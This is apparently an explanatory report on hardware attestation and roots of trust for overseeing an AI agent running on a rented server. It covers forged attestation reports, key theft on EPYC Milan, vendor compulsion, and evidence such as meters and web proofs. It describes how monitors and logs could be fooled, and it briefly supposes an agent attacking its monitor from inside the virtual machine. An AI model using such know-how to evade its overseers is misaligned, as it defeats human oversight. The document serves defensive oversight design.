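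### Open designs for root-of-trust chips

Some projects have extended this openness to hardware. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, and Caliptra is one for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger chips. Gloria Z mentions both, along with the company Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks.

With an open chip design, outsiders can read the circuit description and the first code that runs after a reset. They can check how the chip records measurements and whether any command can expose its private key. For most processors, they have to rely on the vendor's claims about all of this.

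People who can read a chip's design still can't easily check that the factory followed it. Gloria Z describes fabrication and the supply chain as "still quite opaque". Software is easier to check because two people can build the same program and compare every byte. Comparing a finished chip with its design means examining microscopic layers of circuitry, which usually destroys the chip, so an inspector could test only a sample of the chips.

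Open designs don't settle who controls the keys either. Someone has to put a secret into each chip or certify the key that the chip generates, and if that person is dishonest, they can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so that no factory would need to install or store the secret. Someone would still have to record which public key belonged to which genuine chip, and the company would have to trust that record.

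### Small software on a flawed processor

SGX enclaves rely on less trusted software than any other enclave in common use, but their security record is poor. Foreshadow, Plundervolt, WireTap and TEE.fail all extracted keys from them. Foreshadow even extracted keys from Intel's Quoting Enclave, a small program with one main job.

Shrinking the code inside a confidential virtual machine does not protect it from attacks on the platform beneath. Fabricked exposes a guest of ten thousand lines as fully as one of five million, and DDRop replaced a launch measurement without changing the guest's code. Heiser writes that if the hardware is faulty, or if someone can make it misbehave, "all bets are off" even for seL4.

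A smaller guest would have helped in some of the other cases. A simpler, fixed image might never have accepted the environment variables and device tables in the WhatsApp audit. In the StackWarp case, a minimal image might offer neither the remote login nor the administrator rights that the researchers gained, but a corrupted stack pointer could still send the monitor to the wrong instruction.

The company's strongest reason to shrink its guest is to defend against the agent. An agent attacks from inside the virtual machine, through the kernel and the monitor's own interface, so a guest with less code gives it fewer bugs to exploit. Most agents have no control over the hypervisor or the memory slots. If the company wants protection from the provider, it would do better to spend the money on choosing a different provider.

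The processor's own firmware could also benefit from formal proof. A proof about the Secure Processor's firmware could have exposed the missing check behind Fabricked if the proof's hardware model had included the processor's internal network, though the network's complexity would make it hard to model. Outsiders could attempt such a proof using the source code that AMD publishes, but only Intel could do so for Intel's processors.

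## What happens when the attester itself is compromised?

Suppose the company doubts its rented server and asks for another attestation report. If someone has copied the chip's signing key, they can sign a report containing any launch digest, so the new report can look exactly like a genuine one, with a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected digest. Asking more often or for more detail doesn't help, because the same key signs every report.

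The company could add a second component to check the first, such as a separate security chip on the main board, but it would then need a reason to trust that chip. AMD's certificate doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip but not whether anyone else now has a copy.

Only evidence that reaches the company by another route can contradict a compromised attester. If the log shows no payments above the limit and the payment service's statement shows one, the company knows something is wrong but can't yet tell whether the cause is the attester, the monitor or a leaked payment credential. If the two records agree, the company still can't rule out a compromise, because an attacker who only wanted to read the invoices would have left the payments alone.

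### Four ways to get a false report

| What went wrong | How many machines it affects | How someone might notice | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine attester signs something false because an attacker deceived it | Each machine the attacker controls; potentially every unrepaired machine of that model | Researchers or the vendor find the flaw | A fix, and a verifier that insists on it |
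| Someone steals the attestation key | Usually one machine's identity, which the thief can use on any number of computers | Reports from one chip turn up in two places | A new key, or a new chip if the thief has its root secret |
| The vendor or operator signs falsely, by choice or under a legal order | Any machine whose reports depend on that firm's keys | A whistleblower or a court record | Evidence from someone the firm doesn't control |
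| The signature scheme fails | Every machine that uses the scheme, whoever made it | Someone publishes the break | A new scheme with new keys, and often new chips |

Fabricked and DDRop belong in the first row. These attacks deceive the attester but leave the signing key inside the chip, so a fix is enough to make future reports reliable again, provided that one exists and the company can tell whether the server has it. When AMD repaired a faulty signature check in its microcode loader, it released new microcode, but some platforms also needed new firmware before a customer's virtual machine could confirm the repair through attestation. According to Asad and colleagues, the latest version of AMD's attestation report also lists which protections were active at launch and which are active now. A verifier can therefore check for a particular repair instead of inferring it from a version number.

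The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key identifies. An AMD chip's own key identifies one processor. AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative key that hides the chip's identity and identifies only the provider and the firmware version, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). A thief who stole this key could sign reports that seemed to come from any of that provider's servers in the same product line. Hiding the chip's identity gives the provider some privacy, but it also prevents customers from excluding a single bad machine.

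### Versioned keys

AMD's first confidential virtual machines, which came before SEV-SNP, used one permanent signing key per chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker who broke any old version of the firmware could take the key and forge reports for every later version. Updates couldn't repair the damage, because the key never changed.

SEV-SNP uses keys that change with the firmware version. This allows TCB recovery, which means restoring trust after a flaw by updating the faulty component and switching to the new version's keys. Each chip contains a root secret, which its start-up code hashes repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. Newer firmware versions receive a result that has been hashed fewer times.

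A toy chain with five versions shows why this works. The root secret is 18, and the "hash" squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 83.

| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18² = 324 | 75 |
| 4 | 75² = 5,625 | 64 |
| 3 | 64² = 4,096 | 29 |
| 2 | 29² = 841 | 11 |
| 1 | 11² = 121 | 38 |

Suppose the company's server runs version 2, and a flaw lets the provider read that version's secret, 11. The provider can square 11 to get version 1's secret, 38, so it can forge reports for version 1 as well. To forge a report for version 3, it would have to work backwards from 11 to version 3's secret, 29, which is practical only with a toy hash.

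AMD then releases version 3, which receives 29 and signs with a key derived from it. The company tells its verifier to reject anything older, so the stolen 11 no longer works against it. Reinstalling version 2 would only give the provider 11 again.

AMD designed newer firmware to be able to calculate older secrets, so an updated server can keep signing with version 2's key until verifiers have the certificate for version 3's. As Asad and colleagues explain, the attestation report therefore has separate fields for the firmware version that is running and the version whose key signed the report. The company should set its minimum for the version whose key signed the report.

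AMD's real chain has room for 256 versions. The chip repeats the process for each layer of code that AMD can update, so the final key depends on the version of every layer. The scheme works only if nobody learns the root secret. Anyone who learned the 18 in the toy example could calculate every other number in the table, including those for versions that AMD hasn't written yet.

### The root secret of EPYC Milan

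In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that they could obtain this root secret with software alone on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker needs full control of the host, including its stored firmware, but doesn't have to open the case. The company's provider has that control. Other researchers had extracted such secrets from several generations of AMD processors in 2021, but they had to interfere with the chip's power supply.

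An attacker who has the root secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version. Against Fabricked, the company could at least demand a version with the fix. On a compromised Milan server, that demand doesn't help, because the attacker can forge a report showing the demanded version and sign it with the matching key. Updating the firmware doesn't help either, because the root secret in the chip stays the same.

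The hash chain itself did not fail. Asad and colleagues attribute the break to a series of flaws in the surrounding firmware and hardware. Shen and Qin propose better protection for the stored secret, which would require new chips.

AMD's public bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the first part of the attack, in which the researchers ran their own code on the Secure Processor. It describes this as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. The bulletin doesn't mention the part involving the root secret, which Shen and Qin reported to AMD separately in April. According to the reply they reproduce, an internal expert at AMD saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier vulnerability, which AMD had already disclosed.

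This reply is hard to accept because SEV-SNP treats the host as an adversary, and Shen and Qin write that nothing in Milan's permanent start-up code stops a host from going back to old firmware. They point out that the 2021 mitigation protected SEV-SNP customers through the versioned keys, which let a verifier see what firmware a server was actually running. Verifiers lose that protection once someone has the root secret.

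The researchers tested only one Milan model, an attacker has to extract the secret from each chip separately, and the experiment doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness. The company can also avoid the problem fairly easily, because AMD uses a different root key for each product line, apart from one that shares another's. The verifier can stop accepting certificates that lead back to Milan's key, and a forger with a Milan secret can't produce a certificate for a newer processor. The company would then have to give up renting Milan servers, which providers have offered since 2021.

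### SGAxe

Intel replaced SGX's attestation keys after Foreshadow, but in June 2020 researchers published SGAxe, which exploited another leak from the processor's caches. They extracted an attestation key from a machine that had Intel's updates and that Intel's attestation service still accepted. Intel responded with new microcode and another TCB recovery.

SGAxe also showed a drawback of anonymous attestation. To protect owners' privacy, Intel's system at the time let a machine prove it belonged to a large group of genuine processors without revealing which one it was. The forged reports had the same anonymity, so a service that received one couldn't trace it to the compromised machine.

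Five years later, TEE.fail extracted a key from a machine that Intel rated as up to date. Such ratings, like the version check in AMD's reports, cover only flaws that the vendor knows about and has decided to fix.

### Revocation and allow-lists

When a vendor learns of a stolen key, it can add the key's certificate to a public list of revoked certificates, which verifiers should reject. The company's verifier already checks AMD's list, but the list is probably less useful than it seems.

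Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number. Under AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), every chip's certificate has the serial number zero, so an ordinary entry can't identify a single chip. The root key can sign revocation lists under the specification, but the intermediate key that issues the chips' certificates cannot. The list therefore seems better suited to revoking an intermediate certificate, which would shut out every processor in a product line. AMD could refuse to issue further certificates for a compromised chip, but those it has already issued are valid for seven years.

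The company can fill this gap by keeping its own list of chip identifiers to reject. But someone still has to tell the company which chips to add, and a provider that has extracted a key from its own server has no reason to report that server's chip.

Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines certificates for individual platforms and revocation lists, and Intel can revoke one machine's certificate without affecting the others. An owner can also reset a machine's SGX identity, which gives it a new identifier, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The reset accomplishes little unless verifiers also stop accepting the old identity.

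If the company uses an allow-list, accepting only the provider's known chips, a key stolen from a server in somebody's garage fails the check even if nobody has discovered the theft. This makes an allow-list a better defence than revocation against a stranger with a stolen key, but it offers no protection if the thief is the provider, whose chips are all on the list.

Who keeps the list also matters. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a workaround for an earlier attack on them, in which the cloud provider would check a machine against the provider's own list of trusted keys during attestation. Robert Buhren, one of the researchers behind the attack, confirmed that the workaround was effective but stressed that it didn't fix the original flaw and that customers would have to trust their provider. The workaround would suit a customer who fears outsiders, but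 an overseer who needs protection from the provider has to get the list some other way.

### Old logs

Like a firmware patch, revocation does nothing for the reports already in the company's files.

Suppose someone copied the chip's key in March and the company finds out in December. Anyone with the key could have produced the reports that came with the evening logs since March, so the company can no longer rely on those reports to verify nine months of logs. The logs from before March are still good if the company received them at the time, because each of their reports answered a nonce that the company had chosen that day, when only the chip had the key.

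Usually nobody knows when the key was stolen. An entry on a standard revocation list can include the date on which a key probably became unsafe, but somebody has to work out that date. On a Milan server, the theft could have happened as early as 2021, when the processors went on sale, because the chips have always had the weakness and Shen and Qin may not have been the first to find it.

An auditor who receives the logs years later is in a weaker position than the company, because the auditor didn't choose the nonces or see the reports arrive. Anyone with the stolen key, including the company itself, could fabricate a year of harmless logs after the fact and attach matching reports. The company could send the auditor a hash of each log every evening. The hashes would let the auditor check that nobody had changed the logs afterwards, but not that the logs were accurate when they were hashed.

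### False signatures by choice or under orders

A vendor can compromise attestation without stealing any keys, because it already holds them. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". AMD keeps its root keys in hardware security modules, devices built to stop anyone from copying a key. These modules protect against theft, but not against a decision by AMD's management or a court order.

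A vendor could certify a key that belongs to no genuine chip. It could also sign with a real chip's private key if it kept a copy. The forum post claims that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the secrets of every processor they sell, but describes this as speculative.

AMD's own specification supports the claim as far as AMD is concerned. AMD creates a chip's certificate when somebody asks for it and doesn't store it afterwards. The customer specifies the chip and its firmware versions, which may include versions AMD hasn't released yet. On Milan there are four version numbers, three of which run from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255:

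128 × 128 × 128 × 256 ≈ 537 million combinations per chip

Each combination has its own key. AMD could hardly store 537 million public keys for every processor, so it can almost certainly calculate them. Doing so with the hash chain requires a secret from which the private keys can also be calculated. No such inference is needed for the alternative keys for cloud providers, because Asad and colleagues state that AMD keeps the secrets from which those keys derive. The same reasoning doesn't establish what Intel keeps.

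As an example of legal orders, the forum post cites national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records while forbidding the recipient to mention the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post probably overstates what they can do, since the laws behind them cover limited kinds of records, such as subscriber and billing details. A demand for signing keys would more likely need a court order. In 2013, for example, a US court ordered the encrypted email service Lavabit to hand over its private keys during an investigation of a single customer.

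To deceive the company, someone with the vendor's signing keys would also have to control the server or its network connection to replace the real report with a false one. The vendor and the provider would both have to cooperate, which a government can arrange more easily when both are within its jurisdiction. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the servers and signs the attestations, so its cooperation alone would be enough.

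There is a good commercial argument that this won't happen often. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. She argues that the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and that no sensible firm would order its staff to steal from customers when one whistleblower could destroy the business. That is probably enough reassurance for a company that pays ordinary invoices. The post responds that the argument depends on a particular legal and business environment, and it is much weaker when a government cares more about the outcome than about a chip maker's sales.

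An agreement to limit AI development could create that situation, because foreign inspectors at an American data centre would be relying on keys held by American firms. Gloria Z thinks that vendor collusion may not be far-fetched when national security is at stake, and that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a false report signed with a real chip's key. A transparency log of chip certificates could expose a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, but it wouldn't expose the false report, because the certificate for the real chip's key would be genuine.

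### When the signature scheme fails

In every case so far, the signature scheme has worked as intended. If the scheme itself fails, an attacker can calculate a valid signature without stealing the private key or getting help from anyone. Every machine that uses the scheme is then affected at once, and a forged signature is indistinguishable from a real one.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to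 resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show that any attestation system is affected. But attestation depends on signed firmware, certificates and reports, and a break in the signature scheme used for any one of them could let someone forge evidence.

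The company would also struggle to tell which old logs to doubt. Unlike a key theft, a mathematical weakness has no date before which the key was safe, and whoever found it first may have kept it secret. Logs whose hashes the company had already given to an auditor would still be safe from later rewriting, as long as the hash function was sound.

### Keys fixed in the chip

The company could replace a broken signature scheme in its own verifier within days, and it could give the monitor a new kind of key for signing the evening log. A processor is much harder to change, because the chip has to check its first piece of firmware before it can run any software from outside. The manufacturer therefore puts the checking code into permanent memory and fixes the public key, or a hash of it, in the chip. This prevents an attacker from replacing the key, and usually prevents the manufacturer from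 replacing it too.

Changing only the signature scheme for attestation reports wouldn't be enough. Attackers who could forge the vendor's signature on firmware could run their own firmware on the attester and have it sign false reports under the new scheme. The first check the chip makes also has to change, which for many chips means buying a replacement.

AMD's root keys use 4,096-bit RSA, and their certificates last for 25 years. AMD binds the public key to each device. The chips sign their reports with ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer would break both schemes, which has been public knowledge since the 1990s. The January 2025 specification, which covers AMD's server processors up to the Turin generation, has no post-quantum alternative for either.

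NIST approved two replacement signature schemes built only from hash functions, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. In August 2024 it added ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, and SLH-DSA, which is also hash-based. Hash-based signatures suit a key that has to last for decades, because measured boot already depends on the hash function being secure. LMS and XMSS require the signer to track which one-time keys it has used and never reuse one. A vendor that signs a few firmware releases a year can manage that, but it would be risky for a chip that signs thousands of reports and might lose its record of used keys in a power cut.

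ML-DSA avoids this problem, though its signatures are large. At the highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, about four times the size of AMD's whole report today. The size matters little on a server but more on a small security chip.

Open root-of-trust designs began supporting post-quantum signatures fairly early. OpenTitan can check its firmware with SLH-DSA, and Caliptra 2.0 includes hardware for ML-DSA. These designs only help customers whose machines contain them, and servers stay in service for years.

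On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for a faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption. It warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). One example would be a processor that can check only an old kind of signature. The agency also wants operators of national security systems to build in the ability to switch algorithms, ahead of a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

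The newer schemes could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. No production system was affected, and HAWK isn't one of NIST's standards. But a chip maker that had fixed HAWK in permanent memory would now have to replace the chips. As a precaution, chip makers can require every piece of firmware to carry signatures from two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both, but the chip must ship with the code for both.

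## Where else could the root of trust sit?

Almost every check the company makes ultimately depends on a key that AMD or NVIDIA certifies. The company could instead rely on the firm that runs the building, an instrument outside the server, evidence that a dishonest host can't fake, or a combination of these.

| Root of trust | Best argument for it | What the overseer still relies on | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
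|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor vendor | The host can't simply write its own report | The chip's design and keys, and whoever guards the server | Up to about 30% more running time | In wide use |
| Operator of the building | A known firm answers for the machine | The operator's honesty and its inventory | Little computing, but some lock-in | In use on Azure and AWS; Intel's general version is new |
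| Separate device | It can reveal activity that the server doesn't report | Whoever makes, installs and guards the device | New hardware and site visits | Meters exist; most devices built for AI chips are proposals |
| Evidence that needs no trusted host | The host can't fake a result | Mathematics, a second computer, or a notary and an outside service | From 15% extra to 10,000 times the computing | Practical for web requests and small programs |
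| Several independent roots | One failure isn't enough to deceive the overseer | The failures having separate causes | More machines and more false alarms | The parts exist, but few complete systems do |

### The processor vendor

Chip vendors are the default root of trust for good reasons. The chip signs the evidence, so the hosting provider can't forge a report, and the hardware is already in servers that anyone can rent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a program in an enclave takes at most about 30% longer than running it outside one.

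On a public cloud, however, customers can rarely rely on the vendor's root of trust alone. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) examined confidential virtual machines from the largest providers and found that every provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software.

The company's plan to include its monitor in AMD's launch digest would not have worked on AWS, where the digest covered only Amazon's virtual firmware. Customers could rebuild that firmware from its source and check the hash, but they couldn't replace it with firmware that also measures the kernel. A closed-source Amazon tool also modified customers' disk images before launch.

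On Azure, a layer of Microsoft software between the virtual machine and the chip requested AMD's report once, at start-up, and stored it, so customers couldn't add a nonce. Azure's container service gave some programs direct access to AMD's reports, but customers couldn't check the operating system underneath. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes much the same problem a year later: tenants often get guarantees about the platform and its launch but can see little or nothing of the code that then runs.

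GPUs add another dependence. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) lists no way to check a GPU on a managed cloud service without the hardware vendor's own verification service. If the company rented a GPU this way, NVIDIA would both sign the GPU's report and verify it.

The company would have more control at a host such as OVH or OpenMetal, which rents out whole servers without a cloud provider's software layer. But these hosts don't provide a signed statement of where the server is. Customers today therefore tend to get either a named operator or software they can check thoroughly, but not both.

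### The operator of the building

Intel and AMD leave protection against physical attacks to whoever guards the server, so it makes sense to require that party's signature too. Blockchain networks moved in this direction after the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already screened its operators by some means beyond attestation or started to. Secret, for example, lets machines on Azure join without manual approval because Microsoft's signature identifies their host. Other machines must be on an approved list or be voted in.

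The same post compares what the three largest clouds sign for.

| | Google Cloud | Azure | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The same, with a Microsoft layer inside the virtual machine | Amazon's hypervisor, without memory encryption |
| What the vendor signs | A report on the virtual machine | A report that mainly covers Microsoft's layer | Nothing |
| What the operator signs | The hashes of its firmware | A certificate for the virtual TPM that reports on the customer's system | A single document covering the enclave's software |
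| Does this tie the machine to the operator? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What customers can't check | What the firmware does, since its source is closed | Whether the running layer matches its published source | The hypervisor that does the measuring |

Google's signature on its firmware doesn't prove that a machine is in Google's data centre. Google publishes the firmware files, so anyone can run one on their own Intel server and get the same measurement. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that Google also certifies the keys of its virtual TPMs, but a standard TDX report contains no link to that certificate. Google's Confidential Space supplies a token signed by Google, but only for containers, which are packaged applications, and not for whole virtual machines.

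According to the forum post, customers of all three clouds end up trusting the operator. If the company accepts that, Nitro is the simplest choice, because its verifier checks only one certificate chain. With Nitro, the company would depend entirely on Amazon and could not move the arrangement to another provider.

Intel has designed a more portable version. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. It works as follows:

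1. When a provider installs a server, the machine generates an identifier.
2. The provider, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that links the identifier to the owner's name.
3. The machine's attestation reports contain the same identifier.
4. A verifier compares the two identifiers and, if they match, learns whose machine produced the report.

Any hosting firm, even a small one, could vouch for its machines the same way Google does. Verifiers would still have to decide which signers to trust, because the specification names no authority over the signers.

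An endorsement establishes who owns a machine, but it establishes where the machine is only if the owner keeps its machines where it says it does. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine out of its data centre and it would still pass the check. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the specification has no way to cancel an individual endorsement early. Resetting the machine's identity makes the old endorsement useless, but a dishonest operator has no reason to do that. A provider could issue weekly endorsements, but these would help only if somebody confirmed each week that the machine was still in its rack.

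Intel's open-source tools are recent. The first version, which Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could only extract the identifiers, but by July 2026 the tools could also create, sign and check endorsements. Adoption may still be slow. According to the forum post, Intel has described a later version that puts the endorsement inside the attestation report, and operators will wait for it.

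Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" as the general name for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known provider. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) obtains this evidence from two roots of trust, Intel's hardware and a TPM certified by the cloud provider. Both record how the virtual machine started, and a verifier requests the two signed records and compares the parts that overlap. The Intel report also contains a hash of the TPM's key, which makes it hard to combine records from two different machines. Time limits on the replies help to expose a machine that forwards the requests elsewhere.

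The team built this on whole servers rented from Google Cloud. An ownership endorsement doesn't cover the hypervisor, but on these servers another Intel feature measures it. This extra check matters most when the person running the hypervisor and the owner of the building don't know each other.

Some blockchain projects use human witnesses instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a database of machines that it has confirmed as legitimate cloud hardware. Witnesses have to confirm each processor separately, so the method won't scale to a large cloud. When the forum post appeared, outsiders also couldn't query the database. The alliance plans to add the TPM method and continuous monitoring.

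None of this helps the company much, because its server has an AMD processor. Intel's endorsements cover only Intel machines, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that the TPM method needs. Rezabek and colleagues suggested earlier that providers publish lists of their processors' identifiers. This would work for AMD too if the provider let its customers see the chip's identifier. Otherwise, reports signed with AMD's provider-specific key still identify the provider, but not the building.

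The value of an operator's signature depends on what people expect from confidential computing. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues assume that a data centre wouldn't attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. Dionna Glaze, the former Google engineer who sees the technology as a way to make betrayal too expensive, goes further and says that trying to remove the host from the trust boundary is a bad idea. The forum post quotes her as saying, "No security layer has ever been bulletproof."

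Eisoldt and colleagues object that providers advertise something else. Confidential computing by definition excludes the provider from the trusted parties, and some customers need that exclusion. For example, Gematik, a German certification body for health technology, requires technical barriers that stop infrastructure providers from profiling users or accessing their keys.

Glaze probably gives the more accurate account of what today's hardware can do, but that doesn't justify marketing the hardware as capable of more. If a hospital's regulator requires that the provider be unable to look at the hospital's data, the hospital needs a technical barrier and can't rely on the provider's incentives instead.

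### A device outside the processor

A separate instrument doesn't share the processor's flaws. Using Fabricked to forge AMD's reports, for example, would not change the readings on a meter attached to the server's power cable. An instrument can also reveal undeclared work, which attestation can't.

The most ambitious proposals are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Each AI chip would share a tamper-protected enclosure with a second processor that outsiders could audit. That processor would monitor the AI chip's use and could block uses that broke an agreed rule. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could update the rules later. The overseer would still have to trust whoever built the second processor and sealed the enclosure. Gloria Z notes that the literature on such proposals praises the robustness of hardware but emphasises how long it takes to develop.

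Simpler instruments could be available sooner. A network recorder on the company's server could count the data going to each address without reading the encrypted contents. If Anthropic's test machines had had one, anyone checking it would probably have seen that the supposedly sealed environment was connecting to the internet.

A slow cable can enforce a limit without any software. Gloria Z points out that a cable's capacity restricts how much data anyone can send through it. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the only cable out of the room carries 10 million bits a second:

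8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

Inspectors would have more than a week to notice the transfer. The same cable could carry a 256-bit payment key in about 26 millionths of a second, so this kind of limit protects only large secrets.

Power meters are cheaper than new chips and don't expose the data being processed, but they show only roughly what kind of work is under way. None of these instruments could replace the company's monitor, because neither a power meter nor a traffic count can show which file the agent edited.

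Tamper-evident enclosures address the interposer attacks more directly, since someone has to open the server to fit the interposer board. A sealed case can show damage when someone opens it, or erase the keys inside. Nuclear inspectors have long relied on seals and cameras in buildings they don't control. But servers are harder to seal than stored nuclear material, because memory modules and fans fail, and an inspector would have to attend each repair or examine the machine afterwards.

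Apple already combines some of these measures in the servers for its private AI service. Rezabek and colleagues cite these servers as an example of certified hardware with sensors that detect physical access. But Apple controls how the servers are manufactured, installed and run, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't verify the process independently.

The rented server is a poor place for any of these devices. The company would need the provider's permission to install one, and probably the provider's staff to do the work. Those staff could connect a second cable that bypasses the recorder. External instruments suit a treaty better, because the parties can negotiate who installs them, who holds the seals and how often inspectors visit.

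### Evidence that needs no trusted host

A host can run a program and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that lets anyone check that the output is correct. The proof doesn't reveal the program's private inputs, such as a model's weights. Whoever checks it has to trust the underlying mathematics and the checking software, but not the host, the chip or the building.

The difficulty is that making the proof takes far more computing than running the program. Grigor and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that it takes 100 to 10,000 times as much, even for very small models. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 1.8 seconds would take between three minutes and five hours. Their one concrete example is a proof that took about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters. That example used a general-purpose tool, so it is a weak guide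 to what specialised systems can do with language models.

The method is much more practical for small programs. Checking a payment against the company's limit only requires comparing two numbers, so proving that the check ran correctly would take little computation. The proof wouldn't show that the invoice was genuine or that no other payment bypassed the check.

Recomputation is simpler. A second party runs the same program on the same input and compares the results. Repeating everything on N machines costs N times as much, but an auditor can recheck a random sample. If the auditor rechecks 1% of a data centre's declared workloads and the operator has falsified 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

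1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If the operator has falsified only one, the chance is 1%. Spot checks therefore work well against systematic cheating, such as declaring thousands of runs of a small model while training a large one, but poorly against a single diverted payment.

A network recorder makes the sampling harder to evade. In a scheme Gloria Z describes, all of a data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. For each packet, the operator must use previously submitted hashes to show that it belonged to a declared workload, then rerun that workload. The rerun can take place in an enclave so that the auditor doesn't see the model or the data.

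Recomputation requires the program to give the same result each time, which is difficult for agents. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a webpage may have changed since the first run. The operator would have to record the random choices and the web content, and recomputation still wouldn't show that the recorded web content was genuine.

The web proofs in *VET Your Agent* address that last problem. They suit agents that send their prompts to an outside model provider and use other services over the web. Normally the host could alter a model's answer undetected before the agent acted on it. In a web proof, the host makes the encrypted connection jointly with a notary, a separate computer that holds part of the connection's secret key material. Neither can complete the connection alone, and the notary never sees the contents. When the exchange ends, the notary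 signs a commitment to it. The host can then show selected parts of the exchange to a verifier, who can confirm that they came from the real service.

Grigor and colleagues also define an identity document for the agent, which lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof to expect from each. A verifier can then check that an output came from the declared model, using the declared prompt format.

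One study compared web proofs with a method that needs less computation, in which an enclave relays the messages and signs a record of them. It reported the times in seconds for a single message.

| Model | Direct request | Through an enclave | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
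| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

The researchers describe the overhead as typically less than threefold, which is true of the first messages. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct request. The delay grows because each request to a chat model repeats the conversation so far, so summarising older messages would slow the growth. Even six seconds is tolerable for an agent that pays invoices, but not for one that makes hundreds of quick calls.

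The team also built a trading agent that used both methods. It fetched public market prices through an enclave and used web proofs for the model's decisions, which involved a private access key. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with the enclave.

Web proofs replace trust in the host with trust in the notary and the outside service. If the host obtained the notary's signing key, it could forge proofs. Several organisations could share the notary's role, or the notary could run in an enclave. The enclave option took 12% longer in the tests and requires trusting the processor vendor again. The design also doesn't prevent a host from presenting an old proof as a new one.

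Two other limits matter more to the company. The host is one end of the connection, so it can read the invoices and would hold any payment credential the agent used. It can also withhold proofs for some of the agent's actions. The company would know that each exchange it received was genuine, but not whether any were missing, so the host could still hide a payment, which was the original worry about the log.

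### Several independent roots

If no single root is reliable enough, the company can require more than one. Suppose it has three roots of trust and accepts a log only when at least two vouch for it. Each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that two or more fail is the chance that exactly two fail plus the chance that all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

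That is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with one root. But the failures might have a common cause, such as a shared vendor or software library, or a government that can compel all three firms. In the table, each root still has a 5% chance of failing, but part of that chance comes from an event that breaks all three at once.

| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that two or more roots fail |
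|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 4.0% |

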